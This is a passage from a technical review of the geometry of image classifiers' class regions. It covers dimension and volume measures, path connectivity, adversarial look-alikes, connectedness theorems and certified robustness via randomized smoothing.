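These are predictions, but Salvatore and colleagues have already run part of the experiment. To check their distances, they searched for the "truck" region starting from photographs of other classes. These searches travelled slightly less far than those from static, and the two distances were strongly correlated across networks. For a standard network, the finished images must therefore still be close to their starting photographs. Their participation ratio should be far below 3,060, even though the classifier, class and threshold are the same.

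A sampler could avoid this problem by moving inside the region until its samples no longer depended on the starting image. If runs from static, photographs and plain canvases all converged on the same participation ratio, that number would describe the region under the sampler's base measure.

It still wouldn't be the region's dimension in the ordinary sense, which can be worked out without measurement. A network's class probabilities change continuously with the pixel values, so if an image's confidence is above the threshold, all images close enough to it are above the threshold too. For example, an image with a confidence of 0.95 is 0.75 above the 0.9 threshold in log-odds. If the log-odds change by at most 10 per unit of distance, every image within 0.07 is also in the region. This neighbourhood extends in all 3,072 directions, so any region that contains such an image has dimension 3,072,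 whether the network is standard or robust.

The set of images that people call cats also has dimension 3,072, because someone who recognises a photograph of a cat will still recognise it after each of its 3,072 values changes imperceptibly. The figure of 10 to 20 describes how a collection of photographs varies. Comparing it with samples found from static therefore reflects differences in how the images were chosen, as well as differences between people and the network.

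### What the lower figures for robust networks mean

Static can't explain the participation ratio of 250 for the most robust networks. Their searches end at an average squared distance of 600 from where they start, which is more than the 512 between two independent images of static. That is far enough for the classifier's gradient to reshape the image, and it has made the finished images vary less evenly than the static they came from. This is a real difference between the networks, which Salvatore and colleagues found in 18 networks built by many different groups.

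But images with a participation ratio of 250 can still vary in far more than 250 directions. Suppose each image is pure static, made lighter or darker as a whole by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.073, or about 19 brightness steps. The brightness changes lower the participation ratio from 3,072 to about 250, by this reference's own calculation, which ignores clipping. Overall brightness now accounts for 6% of the variance, and the other 3,071 directions vary as much as before. Chun and colleagues cite a rule that if the participation ratio is N, the N directions with the most variance typically hold 70 to 80% of the total. Here the top 250 would hold only 14%.

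The full list of variances is therefore more informative than the ratio. Salvatore and colleagues show that the variances spread out considerably as robust accuracy rises, so more than one direction has changed. Coarse patterns also become stronger relative to fine ones, as in photographs. The samples thus become less like static, but even for the most robust networks, the directions in which they vary most are hardly closer to those of photographs than chance would predict.

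Leftover static also complicates comparisons between networks. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a similar problem with the internal states of transformers, where noise that is equal in all directions pulls the participation ratio up towards the total number of dimensions. The amount of noise differed by a factor of 700 between the models compared, so the ratios could differ for that reason alone. Class-region searches keep nearly all the starting static on standard networks and less of it on robust ones. One could remove most of this effect by subtracting each starting image from the finished one and measuring how the changes vary.

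The threshold may also explain part of the fall. A robust network's confidence on photographs is usually below 0.9, so reaching that threshold takes a longer search and leaves less of the static.

### Volume, dimension and distance

Many high-dimensional sets have small volume, so a class region's high dimension does not show that its volume is large. The argument from high dimension to adversarial examples assumes that it does, then infers from the large volume that the region lies close to every image. That inference needs far less volume than one might think.

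An image's class probabilities add up to 1, so it can't have a confidence above 0.9 for two classes. The ten regions therefore don't overlap, and their average volume is at most a tenth of pixel space, although all ten can have dimension 3,072.

The table compares four simple sets in the pixel space of CIFAR-10. The last column gives the typical distance from a random image to the nearest point of each set. All figures are the reference's own calculations.

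| Set | Dimension | Share of pixel space | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.01 at the centre | 3,072 | below 10^-5000 | 16 |
| Cube of side 0.99 at the centre | 3,072 | 4 × 10^-14 | 0.016 |
| Flat sheet through the centre | 3,071 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Half-space holding a billionth of all images | 3,072 | 10^-9 | 1.7 |

If the flat sheet and the half-space's boundary are perpendicular to the cube's diagonal, an equally weighted sample from any of these sets would have a participation ratio between 3,071 and 3,072. The ratio can't be used to distinguish the sets because it doesn't depend on size. Shrinking a set to a thousandth of its width in every direction leaves the ratio unchanged but divides the volume by 10^9216. The zero-or-one digit classifier described earlier may be a real example, since its "one" region has the full 784 dimensions but seems to fill less than one part in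 10^869 of pixel space.

The half-space is an example of a small region that lies close to most images. Two random images are typically 22.6 apart, but a typical image is only 1.7 from a half-space that contains one image in a billion. The largest standard attack, which changes all 3,072 values by 8/255, moves an image about that far (1.74).

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain the mathematics. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image and ask what share μ of the noisy copies a classifier gets wrong. For a linear classifier, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

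−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. The number of dimensions doesn't appear. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. In 3,072 dimensions, the noisy copies themselves are typically 5.54 away, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends this to errors of any shape. If a fraction μ < ½ of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of all the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Errors are as far away as possible when they fill a half-space. Ford and colleagues estimated these distances for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found them close to this limit.

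The same inequality gives a version for pixel space, because there is a map from Gaussian noise to uniform static that shrinks every distance to at most 0.4 times its original length. By the reference's own calculation, any set that holds even a billionth of pixel space, whatever its shape, lies within 2.4 of at least half of all images.

A large distance from most images to a class region does limit the region's volume. If at least half of all images were 10 or more away from a class region, that region would fill less than one part in 10^138 of pixel space. Robust networks may well have such regions, which would support the view that they accept exponentially fewer images. But a gradient search gives only an upper limit on the distance, because it may have missed a closer image. Using distance to prove that a region is small would require a guaranteed lower limit.

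### The ellipsoid model

Salvatore and colleagues also derive a formula that links dimension to distance. They model a class region as a solid ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions and has no thickness in the rest. The ellipsoid's centre and the starting point of the search are both random points in pixel space, so their squared difference in each direction is 1/6 on average.

In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no thickness, the search has to cover the whole difference, which adds (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the starting point is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the search only has to cover the part that lies outside the ellipsoid. Treating the ellipsoid as a sphere with radius R, the root mean square of its semi-axes, gives

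distance² ≈ (D − d)/6 + (max(0, √(d/6) − R))².

If R is large enough for the second term to vanish, the squared distance is about 470 for d = 250 and 2 for d = 3,060. This matches the observed trend, but only because R is assumed to be that large. For d = 3,060, the second term vanishes only if R is at least 22.6, while pixel space extends only 0.5 from its centre along each pixel axis.

An ellipsoid that fits inside pixel space can't have an R above ½√(D/d), which is 1.75 for d = 250 and 0.50 for d = 3,060. The formula then gives squared distances of at least 492 and 490, respectively. Under this restriction, adding nearly 3,000 dimensions makes almost no difference. (This is the reference's own check.)

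The formula's squared distance also never exceeds D/6, or 512, but the searches on the most robust networks averaged about 600. Indirect search paths and extreme pixel values in the finished images may each account for some of the excess. Real class regions aren't ellipsoids, and some regions inside pixel space, such as the half-space, are very close to typical images. The half-space is close because it cuts right across pixel space, though, and a ball with the same number of dimensions can be far away.

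### Cutting the region with random subspaces

Fort and colleagues had found the opposite trend in 2022 using a different measure. Their method relies on the fact that two random flat shapes in D-dimensional space normally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. In three dimensions, for example, a random line normally meets a random plane but misses another random line.

To apply this to a class region, they take a training photograph of another class and choose d random directions. They then search for a way to raise the class probability by moving the photograph only along those directions. They repeat this ten times for each of many values of d, and fit a curve to find d*, the smallest d at which the search typically reaches a probability of 50%. They estimate the dimension of the region as D − d*.

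Class regions aren't flat, so Fort and colleagues use a result called Gordon's escape through a mesh theorem. They project the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around the starting photograph, much as the stars appear on the night sky. The size of this projection S is its Gaussian width,

w(S) = the average of max(g·x) over random vectors g,

where the maximum is over all points x in S, measured from the photograph, and the entries of g are independent standard normal numbers. The theorem says that a random d-dimensional subspace misses the region with probability at least

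1 − 3.5 × exp(−(√(D − d) − w)²/18)

when w is smaller than √(D − d). The subspace therefore needs at least about D − w² dimensions to hit the region reliably, and w² acts as the region's effective dimension.

The effective dimension depends on the starting point. For a ball of radius r whose centre is a distance R away, it is about D(r/R)². A ball of radius 5 has an effective dimension of 768 from a distance of 10 and 192 from a distance of 20, although it has 3,072 dimensions in both cases. A half-space has an effective dimension of about 3,071 from any distance, because almost every line through the starting point eventually crosses into it. These examples are this report's own calculations. The method therefore measures how much of the view from a photograph the region takes up.

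For a ResNet with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, all ten class regions had estimated dimensions above 3,000, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough to reach any class. Fort and colleagues report that the choice of starting images did not affect the results, which is a clear advantage over the participation ratio of searches from static. However, the search they describe has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so it may find points that are not valid images. If the search missed a region it could have reached, the estimate would be too low.

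The estimated dimension rose as the network got wider and as the number of training images increased from 250 to the full 50,000. Training on randomly shuffled labels lowered it. To study robustness, Fort and colleagues trained networks of 11 widths, each from 15 random starting points. Networks with higher-dimensional class regions lost less accuracy under noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and did better on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur.

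Ensembles were the exception, because averaging the probabilities of several networks improves accuracy but lowered the estimated dimension. For small ensembles, d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. Fort and colleagues suggest that the networks' regions are oriented fairly randomly, so each additional network removes further directions.

### Why the trends differ

The two studies differ in almost every respect:

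| | Salvatore and colleagues | Fort and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | How evenly the finished images vary | How many random directions a search needs |
| Starting images | Static | Photographs of other classes |
| Pixel values | Clipped to between 0 and 1 | No clipping step |
| Confidence threshold | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Networks | Mostly trained to resist attacks | Ordinary training, various widths |
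| Kind of robustness | Worst-case changes | Random noise and corruptions |
| More robust networks have | Lower-dimensional regions | Higher-dimensional regions |

The two kinds of robustness are related, so the difference between them explains only part of the conflict. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise both made CIFAR-10 networks tolerate more noise and moved the nearest errors further away. Noise training increased noise tolerance more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. If region dimension explained robustness in general, we would not expect it to rise with one kind and fall with the other.

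Confidence might account for both trends. Networks trained to resist attacks are less confident, so their regions at 0.9 are harder to reach. If wider networks and those trained on more data are more confident far from photographs, their regions at 0.5 would take up more of the view. Ensembles would fit this explanation too, since averaging networks that disagree lowers the top probability. One could test this guess by multiplying each network's logits by a constant so that all networks have the same typical confidence on photographs they classify correctly.

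A decisive experiment would apply both measures to the same ordinary and adversarially trained networks after this adjustment. All searches would keep pixel values in range and use the same threshold, with separate runs starting from static and from photographs. Salvatore and colleagues' account predicts that regions will still shrink by both measures as robust accuracy rises, regardless of the starting images. If the participation ratio instead depends on the starting images, it reflects the sampler rather than the region. If both trends disappear once the networks are equally confident, the earlier results mainly reflected differences in confidence.

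The experiment should also estimate volume, because the claim that networks accept exponentially many images that people would reject is about the number of images. Adaptive multilevel splitting, the staged method that Webb and colleagues used, is practical for small networks, so researchers could start by comparing ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same small network.

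## Can samples show how regions connect and how near their boundaries are?

A class region is connected if a continuous path inside it joins every pair of its images. A classifier can label two images "cat" even if every path between them passes through images it labels as something else. More samples can't rule this out, because each one tests a single point and not the space between points, so researchers who want to study connectedness have to search for paths.

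A path that stays inside the region shows that the two images at its ends lie in the same piece. Failing to find a path is weaker evidence that they lie in separate pieces, since the search may have missed one. Whether two images are connected also depends on the confidence threshold p0. If the cat probability drops to 0.8 along the best path between two cat images, they are connected at p0 = 0.7 but in separate pieces at p0 = 0.9. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant changes the probabilities, so it can join or split pieces of the region without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

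### Finding a path

Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, start from two images, A and C, that a network confidently assigns to the same class. Their method works like this:

1. Blend A and C in many different proportions and compute the loss of each blend, −ln p(c|x).
2. Find the blend with the highest loss, B.
3. Use gradient descent to turn B into an image B′ with a low loss. Allow only changes at right angles to the line from A to C, so that B can't slide towards either end, and penalise large changes and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.
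4. Check the straight lines from A to B′ and from B′ to C. If the loss is still too high somewhere on one of them, repeat the procedure for that line.

Vrabel and colleagues require a loss below 0.001 along the whole path, which is a probability above 0.999. They found a path for every pair they tried, in several kinds of network. Some recent vision transformers could not meet this standard because even their best validation photographs had a loss of about 0.05, or 95% confidence. In a few tests, Vrabel and colleagues connected these photographs too, but the paths usually needed three or more segments.

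The detours are tiny. In an example with two photographs of jackfruit, B′ looks almost the same as B, and the largest change to any pixel is 1 to 5% of the maximum pixel value. The network doesn't classify a blend of the two photographs as jackfruit, but it does after this small change. Vrabel and colleagues point out that adversarial examples are made in a similar way. The path may exist because the jackfruit region comes close to almost every image, including odd blends, so it doesn't show that the network has learned a smooth range of jackfruit images.

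They also connected two synthetic "golf ball" images using a path with a single detour. One image partly resembled a golf ball, while the other contained only fine patterns or noise. A recognisable sample and a noisy one can therefore come from the same connected piece of a class region.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used a similar search on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), a later version of which appeared as *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks* (2018). Their region for a class contains every image for which the classifier ranks that class first, whatever its confidence. If the straight line between two images left the region, they moved its midpoint to the nearest point they could find inside the region and repeated the process for each half. They tried 1,000 pairs of photographs with the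 same label, 1,000 pairing a photograph with an adversarial example, and 1,000 pairing a photograph with a random image altered to get the same label, and they found a path every time. *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* (2023) also reports paths in all the cases it studied.

Fawzi and colleagues conclude that deep networks create a single connected region for each class. The evidence is good for images like those they tested. They found a path for all 1,000 pairs of photographs, so we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such pairs lack one. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so this is only about one pair per class, and a few classes could have regions in several pieces. A region might also have small separate pieces that contain no photographs and that searches from photographs or random images never reach.

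The evidence for each path is also incomplete, because Vrabel and colleagues checked 500 images along a new path and the confidence could in principle drop between two of them. This is unlikely to matter for most paths, but ruling out such a drop requires a limit on how quickly the classifier's output can change.

### Barriers on straight lines

Vrabel and colleagues also measured how high the loss rises along the straight line between two images. They used 5,000 pairs of real ImageNet photographs from the same class, and 5,000 pairs that combined a photograph with an adversarial example made to get the same label. The highest loss on the line averaged 2.27 for the real pairs and 5.82 for the adversarial ones, which correspond to class probabilities of about 0.10 and 0.003.

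The figure for real photographs is partly due to the photographs themselves. Vrabel and colleagues also report the gap between the highest loss on the line and the loss at its worse end, which averaged 1.00 for the real pairs. The worse photograph in each pair therefore had an average loss of 1.27, or a probability of about 0.28, so many of these photographs were probably already outside the class region at p0 = 0.9. The gap is a fairer measure of the barrier. Its median was 0.47 for real pairs and 5.30 for adversarial pairs, so the probability typically fell by a factor of 1.6 between two photographs and 200 between a photograph and an adversarial example.

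These barriers show that the straight line leaves the region, but the two images may still be in the same connected piece. Vrabel and colleagues connected a photograph of a golf ball to an adversarial image of a revolver. One detour left new barriers on both segments, and further detours removed them.

The difference is large enough to help detect attacks. Vrabel and colleagues trained a detector on the logits and the loss curves between each image and a reference image of its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it classified 93.7% of cases correctly for a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner, compared with 86.8% for the best earlier method in the benchmark. For a simple one-step attack, its accuracy was only 69.8%, compared with 99.6%. They did not test it against attackers who know how it works.

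### Where the boundary bends

Fawzi and colleagues' study of curvature helps to explain why straight lines between photographs do so well. They took 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images and, for each, found the closest point z on the boundary between the predicted class and another class. If F is the difference between the two logits, the boundary is where F = 0, and its curvature at z in a direction v along the boundary is

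κ = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. A curvature of zero means that the boundary is flat in that direction. After a short step of length t, a boundary with curvature κ has bent away from its flat approximation by about κt²/2. With κ = 0.1, for example, a step of length 1 gives a deviation of 0.05.

In the two networks Fawzi and colleagues examined, the boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few. The curved directions were largely the same for different images. They estimated 200 of these directions from 100 training images, and found that the boundary was also strongly curved in the leading ones near images they had not used for the estimate.

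They then measured how much of various changes lies in these 200 directions. For one of the networks, the part of a random change that lies in them is 0.25 times as long as the whole change, as expected by chance for 200 directions out of 3,072. The figure is 0.64 for adversarial changes and 0.10 for the difference between two photographs. In squared length, the curved directions account for about 41% of an adversarial change but only 1% of the difference between two photographs. Moving from one photograph to another therefore mostly avoids the directions to which the network is most sensitive.

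In the ImageNet networks that Fawzi and colleagues tested, a random blend of two photographs with the same label got that label about 80% of the time. Blends of five or more usually didn't, so the regions aren't convex, since a convex region contains every blend of its images. The curvature measurements apply near photographs, but the boundary near static could have a different shape.

### Walking to a look-alike

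Balasubramanian and colleagues used an algorithm called level set traversal to produce their "goose" images that look like a Scottish terrier. The algorithm starts with a photograph of a goose and changes it step by step towards a photograph of a terrier, while trying to keep the goose probability constant.

At each step, the algorithm computes the direction Δx from the current image to the target and the gradient g of the goose loss. Moving along g would change the loss fastest, so it removes that part of Δx and takes a small step in what remains:

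x_new = x + η(Δx − g(g·Δx)/‖g‖²).

With η = 0.01, each step covers 1% of the remaining distance, minus the component along the gradient, which the algorithm removes. Because the level set is curved, even a step at right angles to the gradient can lower the confidence slightly. The algorithm compensates with a second, very small step that reduces the loss, and it stops if the confidence falls more than 0.2 below the original photograph's.

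The walk gets close to its target because each step excludes only one direction out of 150,528. If the network had no effect on the route, 400 steps would leave 0.99^400, or 1.8%, of the original distance. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the root-mean-square difference between the final images and their targets averaged about 2 on the 0–255 brightness scale. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it was about 7, and traces of the original photograph were sometimes visible.

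The walk connects a photograph of a real goose to an image of a terrier that the network confidently labels "goose". The terrier image alone would be unsurprising, since it is an adversarial example made from a photograph of a terrier. Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that confidence usually stays high along the straight line between the goose photograph and the final image, even though the walk itself may be curved. Confidence on these lines averaged 0.96 for the ordinary ResNet-50. For 1,000 ordinary targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, by contrast, the median confidence fell almost to zero between the real photograph and the attacked image.

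A network's goose region can contain two images that both look like the same terrier, only one of which connects to the goose photograph by a straight line that stays inside the region. This difference depends on how researchers found the images. Level set traversal starts from the goose photograph and changes it gradually, keeping the network's confidence in "goose" high along the way. An ordinary attack starts from the terrier and stops when it first enters the goose region.

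Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the lines as a "star-like" structure, with the goose photograph at the centre and an arm reaching towards every image of another class. In a fully star-shaped region, the straight line from the centre to any other image in the region would stay inside the region. The ordinary adversarial examples show that the goose region is not star-shaped around this photograph, so the star describes only part of the region.

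### What the classifier ignores

The walk succeeds because a classifier ignores most of the ways images differ. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed this earlier with an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can turn any such list back into an image. The classifier uses 1,000 of these numbers as its ImageNet logits and ignores the rest.

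Jacobsen and colleagues combined the logits of one image with the outputs of a second image that don't affect its classification, and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. Their network was about as accurate on ImageNet as a standard ResNet-18 (29.5% error versus 30.4%). They also used gradient search to produce such images for an ordinary ResNet-152, though the logits matched only approximately.

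They trace the problem to the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to separate the training classes but not for using all the evidence. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, while training the network to make that prediction fail. The network then has to put any information about the class into the logits.

An invertible network also gives a simple proof that the region is connected. The logits that give a class a probability above p0 form a convex set, because they are the ones for which the sum of exp(z_j − z_c) over the other classes is below (1 − p0)/p0, and this sum is a convex function of the logits. The outputs that the classifier ignores can take any value, so a straight line between the full outputs for any two images in the region stays within the set of outputs that meet the threshold. Running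 the network backwards turns this line into a continuous path of images within the region. Some of these images might have pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, so the proof doesn't guarantee a path within pixel space.

### When must a region be connected?

Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove a similar result for networks that aren't invertible. They show that each class's decision region, the set of inputs on which that class scores highest, is connected if the network meets three conditions. No layer can be wider than the one before it, counting the input as the first layer. Every weight matrix must have full rank, as nearly all matrices do. The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, must be continuous, always increasing and able to produce any real number.

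The proof works backwards from the last hidden layer, where the outputs that favour a given class form a convex, and therefore connected, set. Under the theorem's conditions, the set of inputs that a layer maps into a connected open set is also connected and open. Applying this to each layer in turn shows that the class region in input space is connected. The same argument covers class regions at any threshold p0, because the last hidden layer's outputs that meet the threshold also form a convex set.

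But the theorem doesn't apply to most networks in this field. It covers leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant, but not the more common ReLU, which sets them to zero. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Vrabel and colleagues tested fails two of the conditions, because it uses ReLU and its first hidden layer (4,096 units) is wider than its input (3,072 values). Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein also show that a layer with one more unit than the input can be enough to produce a disconnected region. They see this as a reason to make networks wide, since the best possible classifier may well need disconnected regions. The theorem doesn't imply that trained wide networks have such regions, and the path searches suggest that they mostly don't, at least among the images tested.

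Vrabel and colleagues suggest that high dimension itself makes regions connected, even before training. They base this on percolation theory, which studies grids whose cells are filled at random. In a large two-dimensional grid, a path of neighbouring filled cells crosses from one side to the other only if more than about 59% of cells are filled. In higher dimensions each cell has more neighbours, so a much smaller share is enough. In 3,072 dimensions each cell has 6,144 neighbours, and the share needed is about one in 6,000.

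To apply this to a network, Vrabel and colleagues divide the input space into cubes so small that the output hardly changes within each one, and label each cube by its output. They conjecture that in a randomly initialised network, two inputs with similar outputs almost always have a path between them along which the output stays similar, and that the chance of an exception shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

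Vrabel and colleagues give a proof sketch, but it treats the labels of neighbouring cubes as independent, which is far from true because the output barely changes from one tiny cube to the next. They acknowledge the problem and expect the correlation to make paths more likely, but correlation doesn't always have that effect. For example, a classifier's cat probability could depend on a single pixel and be high when that pixel is nearly black or nearly white, but low in between. Neighbouring cubes would almost always have the same label, yet the cat region would consist of two separate slabs, however many pixels the image has. This classifier isn't a randomly initialised network, so it doesn't refute the conjecture, but a proof would have to show why such networks behave differently.

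The experimental evidence is limited too. Starting from faint noise, Vrabel and colleagues searched for two images that an untrained ResNet-18 with CIFAR-sized inputs classified confidently, and connected them with a four-segment path. The search failed for an untrained GoogLeNet with larger images. The conjecture also covers inputs chosen without reference to the network's weights, whereas this test used images optimised for the network.

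### What a slice can show

Another way to look between samples is to plot the classifier's output on a flat, two-dimensional slice of pixel space that passes through three images. If two images lie in the same piece of a region on the slice, they are connected. But two pieces that look separate may join outside the slice, just as a flat cut through a ring can show two separate discs. Fawzi and colleagues show a slice on which the line between two photographs crosses four other regions, although a path outside the slice connects the photographs without leaving their own region.

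The choice of slice also matters. Jacobsen and colleagues trained an invertible network to distinguish points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. It reached 100% accuracy, and a slice through two random data points showed no problem. But on a slice through a data point and a point constructed to have the same logits, one could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. A slice that shows no such fault is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has none.

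Random slices can make a boundary look much too far away because they rarely contain the short direction to it. If a flat boundary is 0.5 from a CIFAR-10 image, it will appear at least 23 away on half of all random slices through that image, which is more than the typical distance between two random static images. Fort and colleagues similarly criticize earlier work, much of which they say remained local and examined only one or two dimensions at a time.

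Balasubramanian and colleagues used slices to compare networks. They took triangles with a photograph at one corner and two of its look-alikes, such as the goose-labelled terrier, at the others, and measured each network's confidence in the photograph's class at 66 evenly spaced points. The table gives their averages for ImageNet. DeiT-S is a transformer.

| Network | Photographs | Lines to look-alikes | Triangles |
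|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

They conclude that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to large changes. The ResNet-50 results support this, but DeiT-S had lower average confidence on the triangles after adversarial training.

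On CIFAR-10, more than 99% of the triangle points for three adversarially trained networks had confidence at most 0.1 below the photograph's, compared with 81% for an ordinary network. But these networks had only 0.63 to 0.75 confidence on the photographs, so their points could meet this criterion at much lower confidence. Average confidence over the triangles was not clearly different, at 0.79 to 0.89 for the adversarially trained networks and 0.86 for the ordinary one.

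### Upper and lower limits on distance

If a search finds a "cat" image at distance 3 from a photograph of a dog, the cat region is at most 3 away from the photograph. Setting a lower limit requires a proof that no image within some distance of the photograph belongs to the region, which researchers call certification. Exact methods can do this for small networks, but as of 2019 none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal activations.

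Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the problem by changing the classifier. Their smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. If the top label has a share of at least p_A among all possible noisy copies, and every other label has a share of at most p_B, then the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance of

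R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

As before, Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so

R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

In the proof, the worst possible original classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the change in the image. Moving a distance r towards that boundary lowers the top label's share from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − r/0.25) and raises the other label's share from 0.1 by the same amount. The two shares meet at 0.5 when r = 0.32. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is possible without more information about the original classifier.

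A distance of 0.32 is small. Within it, one colour value can change by about 82 of its 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can change by about 1.5 steps each. The noise typically moves the image a distance of 13.9.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original classifier gives other labels to up to 10% of the noisy copies, and may have an adversarial example much closer than 0.32. If it mislabels the full 10%, the inequality that Ford and colleagues used shows that at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.32 of an error.

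In practice, we estimate the shares from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty. The number of copies also limits the radius we can certify. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the label's true share is above about 99.997%, which gives a radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.25. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images as correctly classified within a radius of 0.5, using a classifier with 67% accuracy. For a radius of 3.0 they needed σ = 1, which reduced the accuracy to 44%, and they could certify only 12% of images.

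Certificates can also cover the gaps between the images checked on a path. If two neighbouring images on a line have the same label, each has a certified radius of 0.32, and they are less than 0.64 apart, the smoothed classifier gives that label everywhere between them. For a line of length 20, 33 evenly spaced images would be enough. Proving that a region is disconnected would be far harder, because it requires certifying a complete wall of other labels between two of its pieces. In thousands of dimensions, covering that wall with balls of such small radius would take an impossibly large number of them.

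A more general result, which Cohen and colleagues cite, gives a lower limit on the distance to a class region. Suppose that an image belongs to the smoothed cat region if more than 90% of its noisy copies get the label "cat". If only a share s of the noisy copies of some other image get that label, its distance from the region is at least

σ × (Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(s)).

Suppose we make a million noisy copies of an image of static and none gets the label "cat". We can then be 95% confident that s is below about 3 in a million, so at σ = 0.25 the static is at least 1.45 from the smoothed cat region. To show that the static is at least 10 away, which would imply a tiny region if it held for half of all images, we would have to show that s is below about 10^-327, and random noise can't establish a share that small. Much more noise would extend the guarantee, but the smoothed classifier would then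 be too inaccurate on photographs for the result to be very interesting.
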